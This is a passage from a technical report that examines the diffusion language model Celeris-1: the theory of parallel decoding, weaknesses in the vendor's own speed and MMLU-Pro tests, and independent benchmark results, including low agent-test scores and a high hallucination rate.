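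For n-gram languages, the number of passes needed for nearly optimal perplexity provably doesn't depend on the length of the text. It grows in proportion to (n − 1)/εⁿ, where ε controls how far the perplexity may be from the optimum. With ε = 0.1, this expression equals 100 for n = 2 but 30,000 for n = 4, so this result alone doesn't guarantee a speed-up for texts of ordinary length.

Producing text with no errors is harder than producing fluent text. Feng and colleagues proved that for one hidden Markov model with only 16 different tokens, more than half of the outputs contain an error unless the number of passes grows in proportion to the length. Suppose a model settles two tokens per pass and they clash 1% of the time. A 20-token answer takes ten passes and has a 90% chance of containing no clash, while a 1,000-token answer takes 500 passes and has a chance below 1%. Both answers are equally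 fluent on average, but a single clash can ruin a calculation or a program.

Their experimental results are consistent with this explanation. A small masked diffusion model needed only 32 passes to write 1,024-token texts with the same perplexity as GPT-2 Medium's, an autoregressive model of similar size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, another diffusion model's answers were about 30 tokens long, and its accuracy fell sharply when it used fewer passes than tokens.

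The negative theorem shows only that some languages are this difficult, and English may not be one of them. It also assumes that the model uncovers positions in random order, so it doesn't apply to models that settle the most certain tokens first. Kang and colleagues criticise the work's limited validation on "highly synthetic settings".

*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It proves that diffusion models can produce text in the smallest possible number of sequential steps if they can also write intermediate working. It also shows that models that can revise tokens need far fewer passes for some tasks. One is a parity task, writing a random string of zeros and ones with an even number of ones. A plain masked model can't safely fill in the last digits together, because each remaining digit is equally likely to be zero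 or one until only one is left.

A model that can revise its output could produce a string with an even number of ones in two passes. It first fills every position with a random zero or one. It then replaces all the digits at once, writing a one where the original digit differs from the next and a zero where they match. For the last digit, the next digit is the first. The number of ones is always even because, in a full circuit of the original string, the digits change from zero to one as often as from one to zero.

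This proof shows what a network could do, but training may not produce such a network. Kang and colleagues added revision to a masked model without retraining it and found no improvement on their list tasks. DiffusionGemma was trained to revise, and it accepted about 13 to 26 tokens of actual content at a time in the measurements reported in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026).

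### Which tasks suffer

*ParallelBench* contains 17 tasks that are easy for people and autoregressive models. The tasks differ in how much their output tokens depend on one another. Ten involve a queue of customers, five involve writing, and two are puzzles. Kang and colleagues mainly tested LLaDA 1.5, increasing the number of tokens it finalized per pass.

| Task | Dependence between output tokens | Result with more tokens per pass |
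|---|---|---|
| Copy the queue | None | Accuracy stayed almost perfect |
| Replace the customer at a given position | None | Accuracy was below 50% but stayed stable |
| Replace one customer at random | Limited | Accuracy fell quickly from almost perfect |
| Shuffle the queue | Strong | Accuracy fell fastest, to zero |
| Paraphrase a sentence | Weak | Grammar worsened slightly |
| Write a sentence from unrelated words | Strong | Grammar worsened steeply |

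Shuffling is hard to do in parallel because each name may appear only once. For a queue of four, an ideal model that draws two names per pass succeeds 37.5% of the time, and one that draws all four at once succeeds only 9% of the time. Reversing the queue has only one correct answer, so in principle a model can write every name at once. The puzzles show the same difference. LLaDA 1.5 solved Latin squares, which have many solutions, better than Sudoku when it settled one token at a time, but this advantage disappeared when it settled more tokens per pass.

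Confidence thresholds helped, but no setting suited every task. When the model shuffles a list of names, no name has a probability above 50% until one position is left, so any threshold above 50% makes the model settle the names one by one and get them right. But when it has to replace one random customer in a queue of 20, each customer has a 95% chance of staying, so a threshold of 90% lets the model settle all 20 positions immediately without replacing anyone.

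Kang and colleagues also calculated that the model would have been considerably faster at the same accuracy if it could use the best threshold for each question, but a real system doesn't know that threshold in advance. *Optimal Inference Schedules for Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the best schedule for uncovering tokens and proves that samplers that don't know this schedule in advance cannot, in general, compete with it.

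Kang and colleagues also tested Mercury, a closed commercial model like Celeris-1. Mercury reversed queues of five to 20 names almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling them dropped sharply as the queues grew. Autoregressive models scored higher on shuffling than on reversing. Prompting LLaDA 1.5 to write out its working reduced the errors but took eight times as many output tokens, which undoes much of the benefit of using a fast model.

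Common tests reveal this weakness poorly. The loss of quality from parallel decoding varied much less across the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH and the instruction-following test IFEval than across the *ParallelBench* tasks. A diffusion model can therefore do well on common benchmarks and still fail at a simple task such as shuffling a list.

### Training a model to be certain sooner

A model can fill in more tokens per pass if its predictions reach high confidence earlier. *dParallel* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that confidence in LLaDA spreads mostly from left to right. Confidence is usually high only for tokens next to text that is already filled in, and each new token makes a few more of its neighbours predictable.

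The training method starts with answers that the model itself generated slowly, and discards those with a wrong result. A copy of the model then learns to reproduce the remaining answers from partly masked versions. An extra loss term lowers the entropy of the copy's predictions, but only for tokens it already predicts correctly. The table compares this method with simpler ways of speeding up LLaDA. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and the number of passes is in brackets.

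| Test | Original (256) | Fixed number of passes (64) | Confidence threshold | dParallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 68.6% | 75.5% (72) | 76.1% (30) |
| MATH | 33.5% | 26.3% | 33.2% (97) | 31.5% (46) |
| HumanEval | 38.4% | 19.5% | 37.2% (77) | 40.2% (33) |
| MBPP | 42.4% | 19.6% | 41.6% (68) | 40.8% (24) |

Forcing the original model to settle four tokens in every pass roughly halved its programming scores, probably because one mismatched token can break a program. The threshold avoided nearly all of this loss. Training for certainty then reduced the number of passes further, by about half or more, with small losses on MATH and MBPP. Both parts of the training were necessary. With only the certainty term, the model needed 23 passes on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell to 57.8%.

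This seems to conflict with the proof that even a perfect network makes errors when it settles dependent tokens together. The likely explanation is that training changes which answers the model gives. For example, a model that always outputs "New York" never mixes it with "Los Angeles" to produce "New Angeles". It doesn't matter if a model always phrases the solution to a mathematics problem the same way, but this doesn't work when the task requires variety. Even after Kang and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 on their queue tasks, it failed at random replacement and shuffling when it settled several tokens at once.

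### What to expect from Celeris-1

These results suggest parallel decoding should do little harm in most of the tasks Celeris recommends. A routing label or a score is often only one or two tokens long. Extraction resembles copying, since the document determines the output. Query rewriting is closer to paraphrasing, where the damage was small. Longer and freer text should contain more errors, unless the model takes additional passes.

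The risk of error depends more on whether several answers are possible than on the length of the output. Suppose a customer has two open orders and asks a support bot for a refund without saying which one. A tool call that combines the number of one order with the price of the other would be a "New Angeles" error, even though it is only a few tokens long. Developers can reduce this risk by making the request specific enough to have one correct answer.

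The tasks where parallel generation is least likely to cause errors also gain the least speed from it. A model with DiffusionGemma's block size and stopping rule needs at least two passes for any answer, which together take as long as 6.4 single-token passes. An autoregressive model of the same size would need only five single-token passes to write a five-token label. Smaller blocks would make each pass faster, and Celeris may well use them. But if Celeris-1 is much faster than its rivals on very short answers, model size, a lightly loaded server or fast prompt processing may explain more of the difference than diffusion does.

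This prediction comes from experiments on other models, but developers could test it through Celeris's API by asking the model to reverse and to shuffle increasingly long lists of names. If Celeris reversed the lists well but repeated or dropped names when shuffling, it would have the same weakness as Mercury. If it did both well, it might be settling few tokens per pass on such tasks, or checking its drafts autoregressively.

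## Celeris's own speed and accuracy tests

Celeris ran two main tests, one of speed on long answers and one of accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Celeris sponsored most of the easily found articles about these tests. Those articles repeat the company's figures, so several with the same number reflect only one measurement.

### The long-answer speed test

In its speed test, Celeris timed seven services on ten prompts of about 1,000 tokens, running each prompt five times for a total of 50 timings per service. It switched reasoning off and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. The table gives median response times for four of the services. The last column divides the cap by the response time. Because no answer could exceed the cap, this is roughly the highest average speed each service could have reached over the full response time.

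| Service | Median response time | Highest possible average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | 0.58 s | 1,766 tokens per second |
| Mercury 2 | 3.10 s | 330 tokens per second |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.59 s | 135 tokens per second |
| GPT-5 | 14.78 s | 69 tokens per second |

Mercury 2, the successor to Inception's Mercury, is Celeris-1's most direct rival because it also generates text by diffusion. Celeris reported a median output speed of 1,626 tokens per second for Celeris-1 and 339 for Mercury 2. Celeris-1 was 4.8 times as fast by output speed and 5.3 times as fast by response time. The larger gap in response time means Mercury 2 must have had a longer initial wait, longer answers, or both.

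The figure of 339 is slightly above the highest possible average in the table. Celeris probably measured Mercury 2's output speed from the first token, leaving out an initial wait of at least 0.08 seconds. The median speed and the median time may also come from different answers, which could cause a small mismatch. Celeris-1's numbers are consistent without any such adjustment, since 0.58 seconds at 1,626 tokens per second gives an answer of about 940 tokens.

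Other Celeris material gives the model's speed as 1,664 tokens per second, which is 2.3% higher. Celeris may have run the test twice, or quoted a mean in one place and a median in the other. It is less likely that the timing started at different points, because the gap is only 13 milliseconds on a 940-token answer and the wait for a first token is normally longer.

### Where "24 times faster than GPT-5" comes from

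Celeris's best-known claim is that its model generates output 24 times faster than GPT-5. The response times don't quite give that number, because 14.78 ÷ 0.58 is 25.5. Output speed fits better. If GPT-5 used its full allowance of 1,024 tokens, it averaged 69.3 tokens per second, and the higher of Celeris's two speeds then gives the advertised ratio:

1,664 ÷ 69.3 = 24.0

A speed of 1,626 gives 23.5. This result would also round to 24 if GPT-5's answers fell slightly short of the cap, so the arithmetic doesn't show which speed Celeris used.

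The ratio holds for answers of roughly 1,000 tokens, where GPT-5 spends nearly all its time generating text. Celeris mostly recommends its model for much shorter outputs. If GPT-5 took one second to return a one-word routing label and Celeris-1 took 158 milliseconds, Celeris-1 would be about six times as fast. That would be a quarter of the advertised ratio, though still a large advantage for a voice agent or a search box.

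GPT-5 was also an easy model to beat on speed. OpenAI released it in August 2025, so it was nearly a year old when Celeris ran the test, and it was never OpenAI's fast option. Three weeks after Celeris-1 came out, OpenAI was offering selected customers a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens per second (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). Celeris-1's output speed is a little over twice that figure.

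Mercury 2 is a better comparison, but Celeris's measurement of its speed looks low. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a leaderboard of third-party measurements, listed Mercury 2 at 1,075 tokens per second six weeks before Celeris's test, about three times the speed Celeris measured.

### Weak points in the timing

Celeris didn't time every service in the same way. This matters more for fast services, because a tenth of a second is 17% of Celeris-1's response time but less than 1% of GPT-5's. If Celeris-1 had an initial wait of 0.1 seconds, leaving it out would raise the model's speed from 1,626 to about 1,960 tokens per second. Inconsistent timing could therefore noticeably shift the comparison between fast services in either direction, but it couldn't produce a gap as large as the one between Celeris-1 and GPT-5.

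Celeris also used each provider's own token counts. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so the same 750-word answer might count as 1,000 tokens on one service and 1,100 on another. If both services delivered the answer in the same time, the second would appear 10% faster. Measuring characters per second would have avoided this. Response time doesn't depend directly on the token count, but the 1,024-token cap covers less text for a model that splits words more finely.

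The cap cut off some answers before they were finished. It reasonably keeps the lengths similar, and a truncated answer still shows how fast a service generates text. But 14.78 seconds for a truncated answer understates how long a user would wait for the complete one. The cap also hides differences in how wordy the models are. Giving the same answer in half as many tokens would halve the writing time, but the test doesn't measure that saving when it cuts off both answers at the same length.

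Celeris excluded one failed request. One failure among 50 timings moves the median by at most half a place, so the exclusion has almost no effect on the result. It would matter more in a test of reliability, which would need far more than 50 requests.

Server traffic is a more serious limitation. Celeris ran its benchmarks around the release date, so its servers were probably quiet, while OpenAI, Google and Inception were serving paying customers. Quiet servers would have helped Celeris-1 in particular, because a diffusion model's speed advantage shrinks on a busy server. The medians also don't show the slowest responses, which are the ones a caller would notice when talking to a voice agent.

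Celeris-1 is still fast despite these problems, and its speed is some evidence of how it works. An ordinary autoregressive model serving one user on a single H100 could write 1,626 tokens per second only if it read about 2 GB of weights per token, or roughly 2 billion parameters at one byte each. Very few models that small would score 75.9% on MMLU-Pro without a reasoning mode. Celeris-1's speed and score together therefore suggest that it produces several tokens per pass. This isn't proof, because an autoregressive model could also run faster with newer chips, several chips working together or speculative decoding.

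### The accuracy test

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, health, economics and history. About two fifths of the questions are in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering. Most questions offer ten answers, so guessing earns about 10%. The older MMLU test offered four and relied more on recall. A typical MMLU-Pro physics question might describe a circuit and list ten currents, several of which result from common mistakes, and the model has to calculate the right one.

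Celeris ran the full test with five worked examples in each prompt and the reasoning budget set to zero. The last column below shows how many answers were wrong, calculated from the scores.

| Model | Score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.9% | about 2,180 |
| Celeris-1 | 75.9% | about 2,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.0% | about 3,250 |
| Mercury 2 | 63.7% | about 4,370 |

The test has so many questions that chance shifts each score by less than one percentage point either way, so the ranking of the four models is reliable for this set-up. Celeris-1 made a third more errors than GPT-5 and a third fewer than Mercury 2. Its score also looks sound, since Artificial Analysis lists it at 78%.

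Celeris held its rivals back by switching off reasoning in GPT-5 and Mercury 2, which can both reason before answering. Celeris-1 has no reasoning mode. The comparison is fair for developers who need a reply in a fifth of a second, because they couldn't wait for a model to reason. It is a poor basis for calling Celeris-1's accuracy near-frontier, because developers with hard problems use frontier models with reasoning on. The test supports only the narrower claim that Celeris-1 comes within six points of GPT-5, a year-old OpenAI model, when GPT-5 answers without reasoning.

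The speed figure above is for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the accuracy figure is for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so together they don't show that Celeris-1 is both faster and more accurate than the same Google model.

### How much working fits into 158 milliseconds

Celeris's material gives 158 milliseconds as the median response time for short prompts in one place and as the median time per question on MMLU-Pro in another. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because the five worked examples in an MMLU-Pro prompt can easily add a thousand tokens.

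If the 158-millisecond figure comes from MMLU-Pro, Celeris-1 scored 75.9% at that speed. If it comes from a separate set of short prompts, the MMLU-Pro answers may have taken much longer.

One way to check is to ask how much the model could have written in that time. At the speed from the long-answer test, the limit is

0.158 s × 1,626 tokens per second = 257 tokens

or about 190 English words. The real figure must be lower, since the 158 milliseconds also have to cover the network and the processing of the prompt. Valiopt measured an average of 110 milliseconds for complete replies from Celeris-1. If nearly all of that was overhead, only 48 milliseconds would remain for writing, enough for about 80 tokens. So a typical answer could have contained somewhere between 80 and 257 tokens, assuming that the model writes short answers as fast as long ones.

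That leaves room for a few lines of working. A reasoning budget of zero turns off the separate reasoning stage, but a model can still work through a problem in its answer, and the worked examples that usually accompany MMLU-Pro encourage this. Eighty tokens are plenty for eliminating wrong options in a history question, while a multi-step calculation might need a few hundred. But fewer than half of the questions are in heavily mathematical fields, so Celeris-1 could have answered most of the others briefly, spent half a second or more on the calculations, and still had a median of 158 milliseconds.

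The figure is therefore plausible for MMLU-Pro, even if the model did some working before choosing each letter. At its speed in the long-answer test, GPT-5 would have written about 11 tokens in the same time, and would have needed 3.7 seconds to write 257.

A table of response times and answer lengths by subject would resolve most of this. It would show whether Celeris-1 was still accurate on the questions it answered fastest, which a developer with a strict time limit needs to know.

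### Three other scores

Celeris also reported 93.7% on GSM8K, 80.8% on IFEval and 81.4% on DROP. The GSM8K score is far above the roughly 76% that LLaDA reached with its best settings. But GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, no longer separates good models from very good ones, and its problems have been online for years, so many models have probably been trained on some of them.

DROP is closer to the work Celeris intends the model to do. The model reads a paragraph, often a report of an American football game or a passage of history, and answers a question that requires counting, adding or comparing details in it. One question might be how many yards longer the first touchdown pass was than the second. This resembles extracting values from an invoice and checking the total. DROP scoring usually gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, so a score of 81.4% doesn't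 necessarily mean that four in five answers were exactly right.

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words or using no commas. It can be scored by the share of individual instructions followed or by the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction, and the first method gives higher scores. By either method, Celeris-1's 80.8% means it failed nearly one time in five. That is a lot for a model whose output often goes straight into other software, where a label in the wrong format can stop an automated process just as a wrong label can. Celeris later added structured output, which should prevent many of these formatting failures.

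Tokens can clash when the model chooses them together, and these tests are poor at detecting that. Kang and colleagues showed this for GSM8K and IFEval, and MMLU-Pro has a similar weakness because only the final letter counts. Clashing words in the working don't affect the score unless they change which option the model picks.

Celeris measured Celeris-1's highest speeds on answers of about 940 tokens, but tested its accuracy mostly on answers consisting of a letter, a number or a short phrase. To learn whether the model gives up accuracy for speed on long answers, a tester would have to time and grade the same answers, for example by asking for programs of several hundred tokens and running them.

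## Independent measurements of Celeris-1

Outside testing avoids some of the weaknesses in Celeris's own comparison. Artificial Analysis sends the same prompts to every service several times a day, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm prohibits companies from giving its requests better hardware or smaller batches than ordinary customers get, and checks for this by repeating tests from separate accounts.

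### Speed since launch

| Date (2026) | Output speed, tokens per second | Time to first token | Period the speed covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | about 2,158 | – | After the first token |
| September | 1,301–1,412 | 0.58–0.59 s | After the first token |
| October | 1,464–1,581 | 0.55–0.57 s | After the first token |
| Late November | 720 | 0.73 s | The whole request |

The firm changed its definition of output speed before publishing the last figure, so the sharp drop is not evidence that the model slowed down. The change does not explain the earlier differences, some of which are just noise. In September, for example, Artificial Analysis gave both 1,412 and 1,301 on a single page, presumably because it updated the headline and the table at different times.

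The fall of about a third between August and September is too large for that. It may be due to prompt length. The September figures are for 10,000-token prompts, the default in the firm's speed test since March. At launch, Celeris-1 couldn't accept prompts that long, because its context window held only 8,192 tokens. Unless Celeris had already enlarged the window by early August, the 2,158 figure must come from shorter prompts, most likely the firm's 1,000-token ones. Longer prompts slow generation somewhat, because the GPU has to read more stored context on each pass. Celeris also cut its prices by about 90% around this time, and new customers may have made its servers busier.

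The August speed agrees well with Celeris's own long-answer test. At 2,158 tokens per second, an answer of 940 tokens takes 0.44 seconds, which leaves 0.14 of the reported 0.58 seconds for the initial wait. That is plausible for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so Celeris's measurement looks sound. At October's speed and initial wait, the same answer would take about 1.2 seconds, though those figures were measured with a prompt ten times as long.

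### The change of definition

Until November, the firm measured output speed from the arrival of the first token. Since 3 November, it has divided the number of output tokens by the total time from sending the request to receiving the last token. The October figures from Artificial Analysis show how much difference this makes. The initial wait was 0.56 seconds and the speed after it was 1,538 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer took

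0.56 s + 500 ÷ 1,538 s = 0.89 s

By the new definition, the speed is 500 ÷ 0.89, or about 560 tokens per second. The model spends nearly two thirds of that time on the initial wait. Longer answers spread the wait over more tokens, and shorter ones do the opposite:

| Length of answer | Total time | Speed over the whole request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.57 s | 35 tokens per second |
| 500 tokens | 0.89 s | about 560 |
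| 2,000 tokens | 1.86 s | about 1,075 |

The late-November figure appears to be 720 in Artificial Analysis's listing. With its October performance, Celeris-1 would get the same figure for an answer of about 760 tokens, so it may not have slowed down.

The numbers can't prove that it didn't, because the firm changed several other things on the same day. The headline speed is now an average over prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and over agent tasks, in which the model works through a job in several turns. All of these run under concurrent load, which could slow a diffusion model more than an autoregressive one. The firm also now uses each provider's own token counts instead of counting every answer with the same OpenAI tokenizer. A request that fails on the provider's side counts as a speed of zero.

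The new definition is probably fairer to Celeris-1's rivals. A diffusion model may finish many tokens before it sends any of them. Under the old definition, the time spent on that first batch counted towards the initial wait and didn't lower the output speed. A service that prepared an entire answer and then released it in a burst could have recorded a very high speed.

Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Celeris-1* listed an initial wait of 1.70 seconds in early November, just after the change, 0.66 seconds by the middle of the month and 0.68 in early December. The first figure may have been higher because the firm had few measurements by then. The later figures are good compared with the late-November median of 1.94 seconds for non-reasoning models at similar prices.

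Reliability fell slightly over the same weeks. Artificial Analysis recorded no failed requests in mid-November, but its *Celeris-1 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gave a failure rate of 1.9% in early December. At that rate, if failures are independent, a system that calls the model four times per customer question would have at least one failure on about 7% of questions. Each figure covers only five days, so it's too early to call this a trend.

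None of these measurements covers the response time Celeris advertises most, 158 milliseconds on short prompts. The testing firm stopped measuring speed on 100-token prompts in March, four months before Celeris-1 came out, and its shortest prompts are now about 1,000 tokens long.

### The disagreement over Mercury 2

Under the old definition, the firm measured Mercury 2, Inception's diffusion model, at about 1,110 tokens per second, while Celeris reported 339. The change of definition may explain this gap better than a temporary slowdown, which is unlikely to produce such a large difference.

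Celeris measured a median response time of 3.10 seconds for Mercury 2, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. At 1,110 tokens per second, generating 1,024 tokens takes 0.92 seconds, which would leave a wait of 2.2 seconds before the first token. Dividing 1,024 tokens by the full 3.10 seconds gives 330 tokens per second, close to the speed that Celeris published. So Celeris probably divided the tokens by all or nearly all of the response time, while the outside testers started timing at the first token.

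This is an inference, but the newer measurements support it. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2* now lists the model at 338 tokens per second, by a definition that includes the wait. The match with Celeris's 339 is partly luck, since Artificial Analysis uses longer prompts on average and treats Mercury 2 as a reasoning model, whereas Celeris switched reasoning off. Inception's servers may also have been busy when Celeris ran its test.

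If the inference is right, Celeris didn't start timing Mercury 2 at the first token, although Celeris's numbers alone had suggested that it did. With a two-second wait, timing from the first token would have given about 1,100, not 339.

Celeris would then have treated the two diffusion models alike, because its speed for Celeris-1 also covers the whole response. What its comparison hides is that Mercury 2 lost mainly by starting late, not by writing slowly. Celeris-1's lead also depends heavily on who measures it and how:

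| Measurement | Celeris-1 | Mercury 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris, July | 1,626 | 339 | 4.8 |
| Artificial Analysis, after the first token | 1,538 | 1,110 | 1.4 |
| Artificial Analysis, whole request | 720 | 338 | 2.1 |

Celeris-1 is faster than Mercury 2 on every measure, but its lead in outside measurements is about half of what Celeris claimed, or less. Inception has replaced Mercury 2 with Mercury 2.5.

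### Scores on knowledge, science and code

Artificial Analysis tests accuracy by giving models clear instructions but no worked examples, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models without a reasoning mode, such as Celeris-1, may write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, which leaves plenty of room to work through a problem before answering. The table gives Celeris-1's scores, with a range where two sets of published results differ by a point.

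| Test | Task | Celeris-1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Choose one of ten answers to an academic question | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond | Choose one of four answers to a hard question in biology, physics or chemistry | 63% |
| AA-LCR | Answer a question using about 100,000 tokens of reports, legal papers and other documents | 37–38% |
| SciCode | Write Python code for one step of a scientific calculation | 21–22% |
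| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer an expert-level question in mathematics, science or the humanities | 7% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer a question about a long professional document and satisfy every grading criterion | 1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete a technical job by typing commands into a computer | 0% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out a business procedure across several simulated office applications | 0% |

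On MMLU-Pro, Celeris-1 scored two points higher than in Celeris's own test, although the firm gave it no worked examples.

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. With so few questions, chance could move a score by several points. Guessing also raises scores, since about one random guess in four is right. If Celeris-1 guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, a score of 63% would mean it knew the answers to about half of the questions. The same calculation for MMLU-Pro gives about three quarters.

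For comparison, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models available, scored 78% on MMLU-Pro and 65% on GPQA Diamond, with somewhat different prompts. Celeris-1 therefore performs about as well on these two tests as the best models did nearly two years before its release, and it runs much faster.

AA-LCR tests how well Celeris-1 uses its larger context window. The test requires a window of at least 128,000 tokens, so the firm can't have run it in full on the launch version. The score of 37–38% supports Celeris's advice to use a different model for very long texts. It doesn't mean that the model misreads most long documents, because the questions are hard by design and require combining information from several documents. Looking up a single date or price should be much easier.

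Parallel writing could do more damage on SciCode, because one inconsistent variable name can break a program. Such errors may explain the low score, but the model may also lack scientific knowledge or programming skill. Finding the cause would require reading the failed programs, and the firm publishes only the score.

### Why the index fell from 12 to 6

The firm combines the results of its main tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Celeris-1 scored 12 under version 4.1, which was in use when the model came out, and about 6 under version 4.3. The score fell because the firm replaced some of the tests, not because the model's answers got worse.

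Artificial Analysis (2026) published the test weights for version 4.1 in June, and its methodology lists the weights for version 4.3. Multiplying each of Celeris-1's scores by the test's weight shows how many points each test contributed.

| Test | Points in version 4.1 | Points in version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.8 | Removed |
| AA-LCR | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| SciCode | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 0.9 | 1.1 |
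| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding wrong answers | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | Not included | 0.1 |
| Agent tests and research physics | about 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **6.4** |

The calculated total for version 4.3 matches the published 6.3 to within rounding. For version 4.1, the last entry is 12 minus the known contributions.

GPQA Diamond had supplied nearly a third of Celeris-1's points. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it in early September because the best models had nearly solved it, and added GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in long projects. Later that month, according to its announcement, Artificial Analysis replaced two earlier agent tests with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. The two earlier tests had probably supplied most of the remaining 2 points, which would correspond to an average score of around 7%. Changes to the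 other weights had almost no effect.

Stronger models also lost points, but a smaller share of their scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 51 under version 4.3. It lost about a fifth of its score, while Celeris-1 lost about half.

The score of 6 also doesn't reflect how far the model sometimes falls below the bottom of the scale. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, graders compare pairs of submissions and the firm turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. Celeris-1's rating is 152, compared with 1,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort. The index counts every rating below 500 as zero, so Celeris-1's rating could rise by more than 300 points without raising its index score.

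The firm has not published a score for Celeris-1 on version 5, the current index, and doesn't seem to have run several of that version's tests on the model. The known results would contribute about 2 points if the model's AA-Omniscience scores carried over unchanged.

### A good exam score and a zero on agent tests

Celeris says its model offers "frontier-level reasoning". The MMLU-Pro score supports that claim most strongly, and the agent tests support it least. The leading models scored 53 points on version 4.3 of the index, more than eight times Celeris-1's score.

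MMLU-Pro is no longer very useful for comparing frontier models. The firm dropped it from the index in January 2026, along with tests of programming and competition mathematics. VentureBeat attributed the overhaul to leading models having become too good for the older tests to separate them. MMLU-Pro's questions are public, so they may also be in training data. And because the test is multiple choice, a model can eliminate options or recognise an answer it couldn't have produced unaided. Celeris-1 scores 7% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has much harder questions and usually requires a model to produce the answer itself, so its weakness isn't limited to agent work.

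Errors accumulate in agent tests. A model that chooses the right action 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish about 35% of ten-step tasks but only 0.5% of fifty-step tasks. Two models that score similarly on single questions can therefore have very different success rates on long tasks. A capable agent also has to notice when a command has failed and try something else, which multiple-choice questions don't test.

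Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration and data processing. The firm runs each task three times, and an attempt counts only if it passes every check. Each success in the 198 attempts adds half a percentage point to the score, so Celeris-1 succeeded at most once. The set-up gives the model up to 500 steps and never summarises earlier ones. Celeris-1's window of 131,072 tokens allows an average of 262 tokens per step, including the computer's output, so on a long task the model could fill its window before using all its steps.

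AutomationBench-AA is more revealing because it gives partial credit. One of its 657 tasks might involve finding a customer's complaint in one application, updating a record in another and notifying a colleague. A model earns credit for each objective it completes, but gets nothing for the task if it breaks a rule, for instance by changing a record it should have left alone. Celeris-1's score of 0% means that it completed almost no objectives, or that it broke a rule on nearly every task where it completed any. The published score doesn't distinguish between the two.

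Parallel writing could contribute to these results, since a tool call with mismatched arguments fails. A small model size and the lack of a reasoning mode are each at least as likely a cause. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor matters without knowing the model's size.

The zeros matter little for routing or scoring text, because these jobs take one step. They matter much more to anyone who planned to build an autonomous agent on the model after seeing that Celeris had added tool calling. These results contradict the claim of frontier-level reasoning. A more defensible description is a very fast model with solid general knowledge that does well on short questions.

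### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

Artificial Analysis tested Celeris-1 on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that penalises guessing. The version it used had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Celeris-1 answered 11.0% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 92.8%. The *AA-Omniscience* paper defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

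The test's own index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Celeris-1 failed to answer 89.0% of the questions correctly, and was wrong, rather than silent or partly right, on 92.8% of those:

wrong answers = 0.928 × 89.0% = 82.6%

index = 11.0 − 82.6 = −71.6

Celeris-1 answered 660 of the 6,000 questions correctly and about 4,960 incorrectly. It declined or gave a partial answer to the other 380 or so. The lowest possible index is −100, and a model that refused every question would score 0, well above Celeris-1.

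Newer models look far better, but the firm changed this test as well. In October, it cut the test to 3,000 questions for version 1.1, removing those that had become too easy and adding new ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4% on that version, and in November the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm warns against comparing scores between versions directly. But the hallucination rate should have changed less than the share of correct answers, because it excludes questions that a model answers correctly, which include most of the easy ones. The change of version is unlikely to explain a gap between 93% and 4%.

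Comparisons on the original version of the test are safer, and they make frontier models look worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, had a rate of 92%, practically the same as Celeris-1's. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51%. So diffusion is probably not what makes Celeris-1 guess. Size isn't a good explanation either, since the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model can get such a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, which suggests that willingness to guess depends largely on training.

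The same hallucination rate produces far fewer wrong answers in a model that knows more. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, answered 67% of the original questions correctly and had an index of 43, so it must have been wrong on 24% of all questions. That gives it a hallucination rate of 73%, compared with 93% for Celeris-1. The difference in wrong answers is much larger, at about one question in four for Claude and more than four in five for Celeris-1.

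The test measures recall from memory, but in most of the jobs that Celeris recommends, the prompt contains the necessary information. An 83% share of wrong answers on this test therefore doesn't predict a similar error rate when the model extracts a total from an invoice. If the invoice has no total, however, a model that rarely declines to answer may supply a number anyway. Developers can check for this before launch by removing the answer from some test documents and counting how often Celeris-1 reports that it is missing.

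## Experiments on diffusion models with published designs

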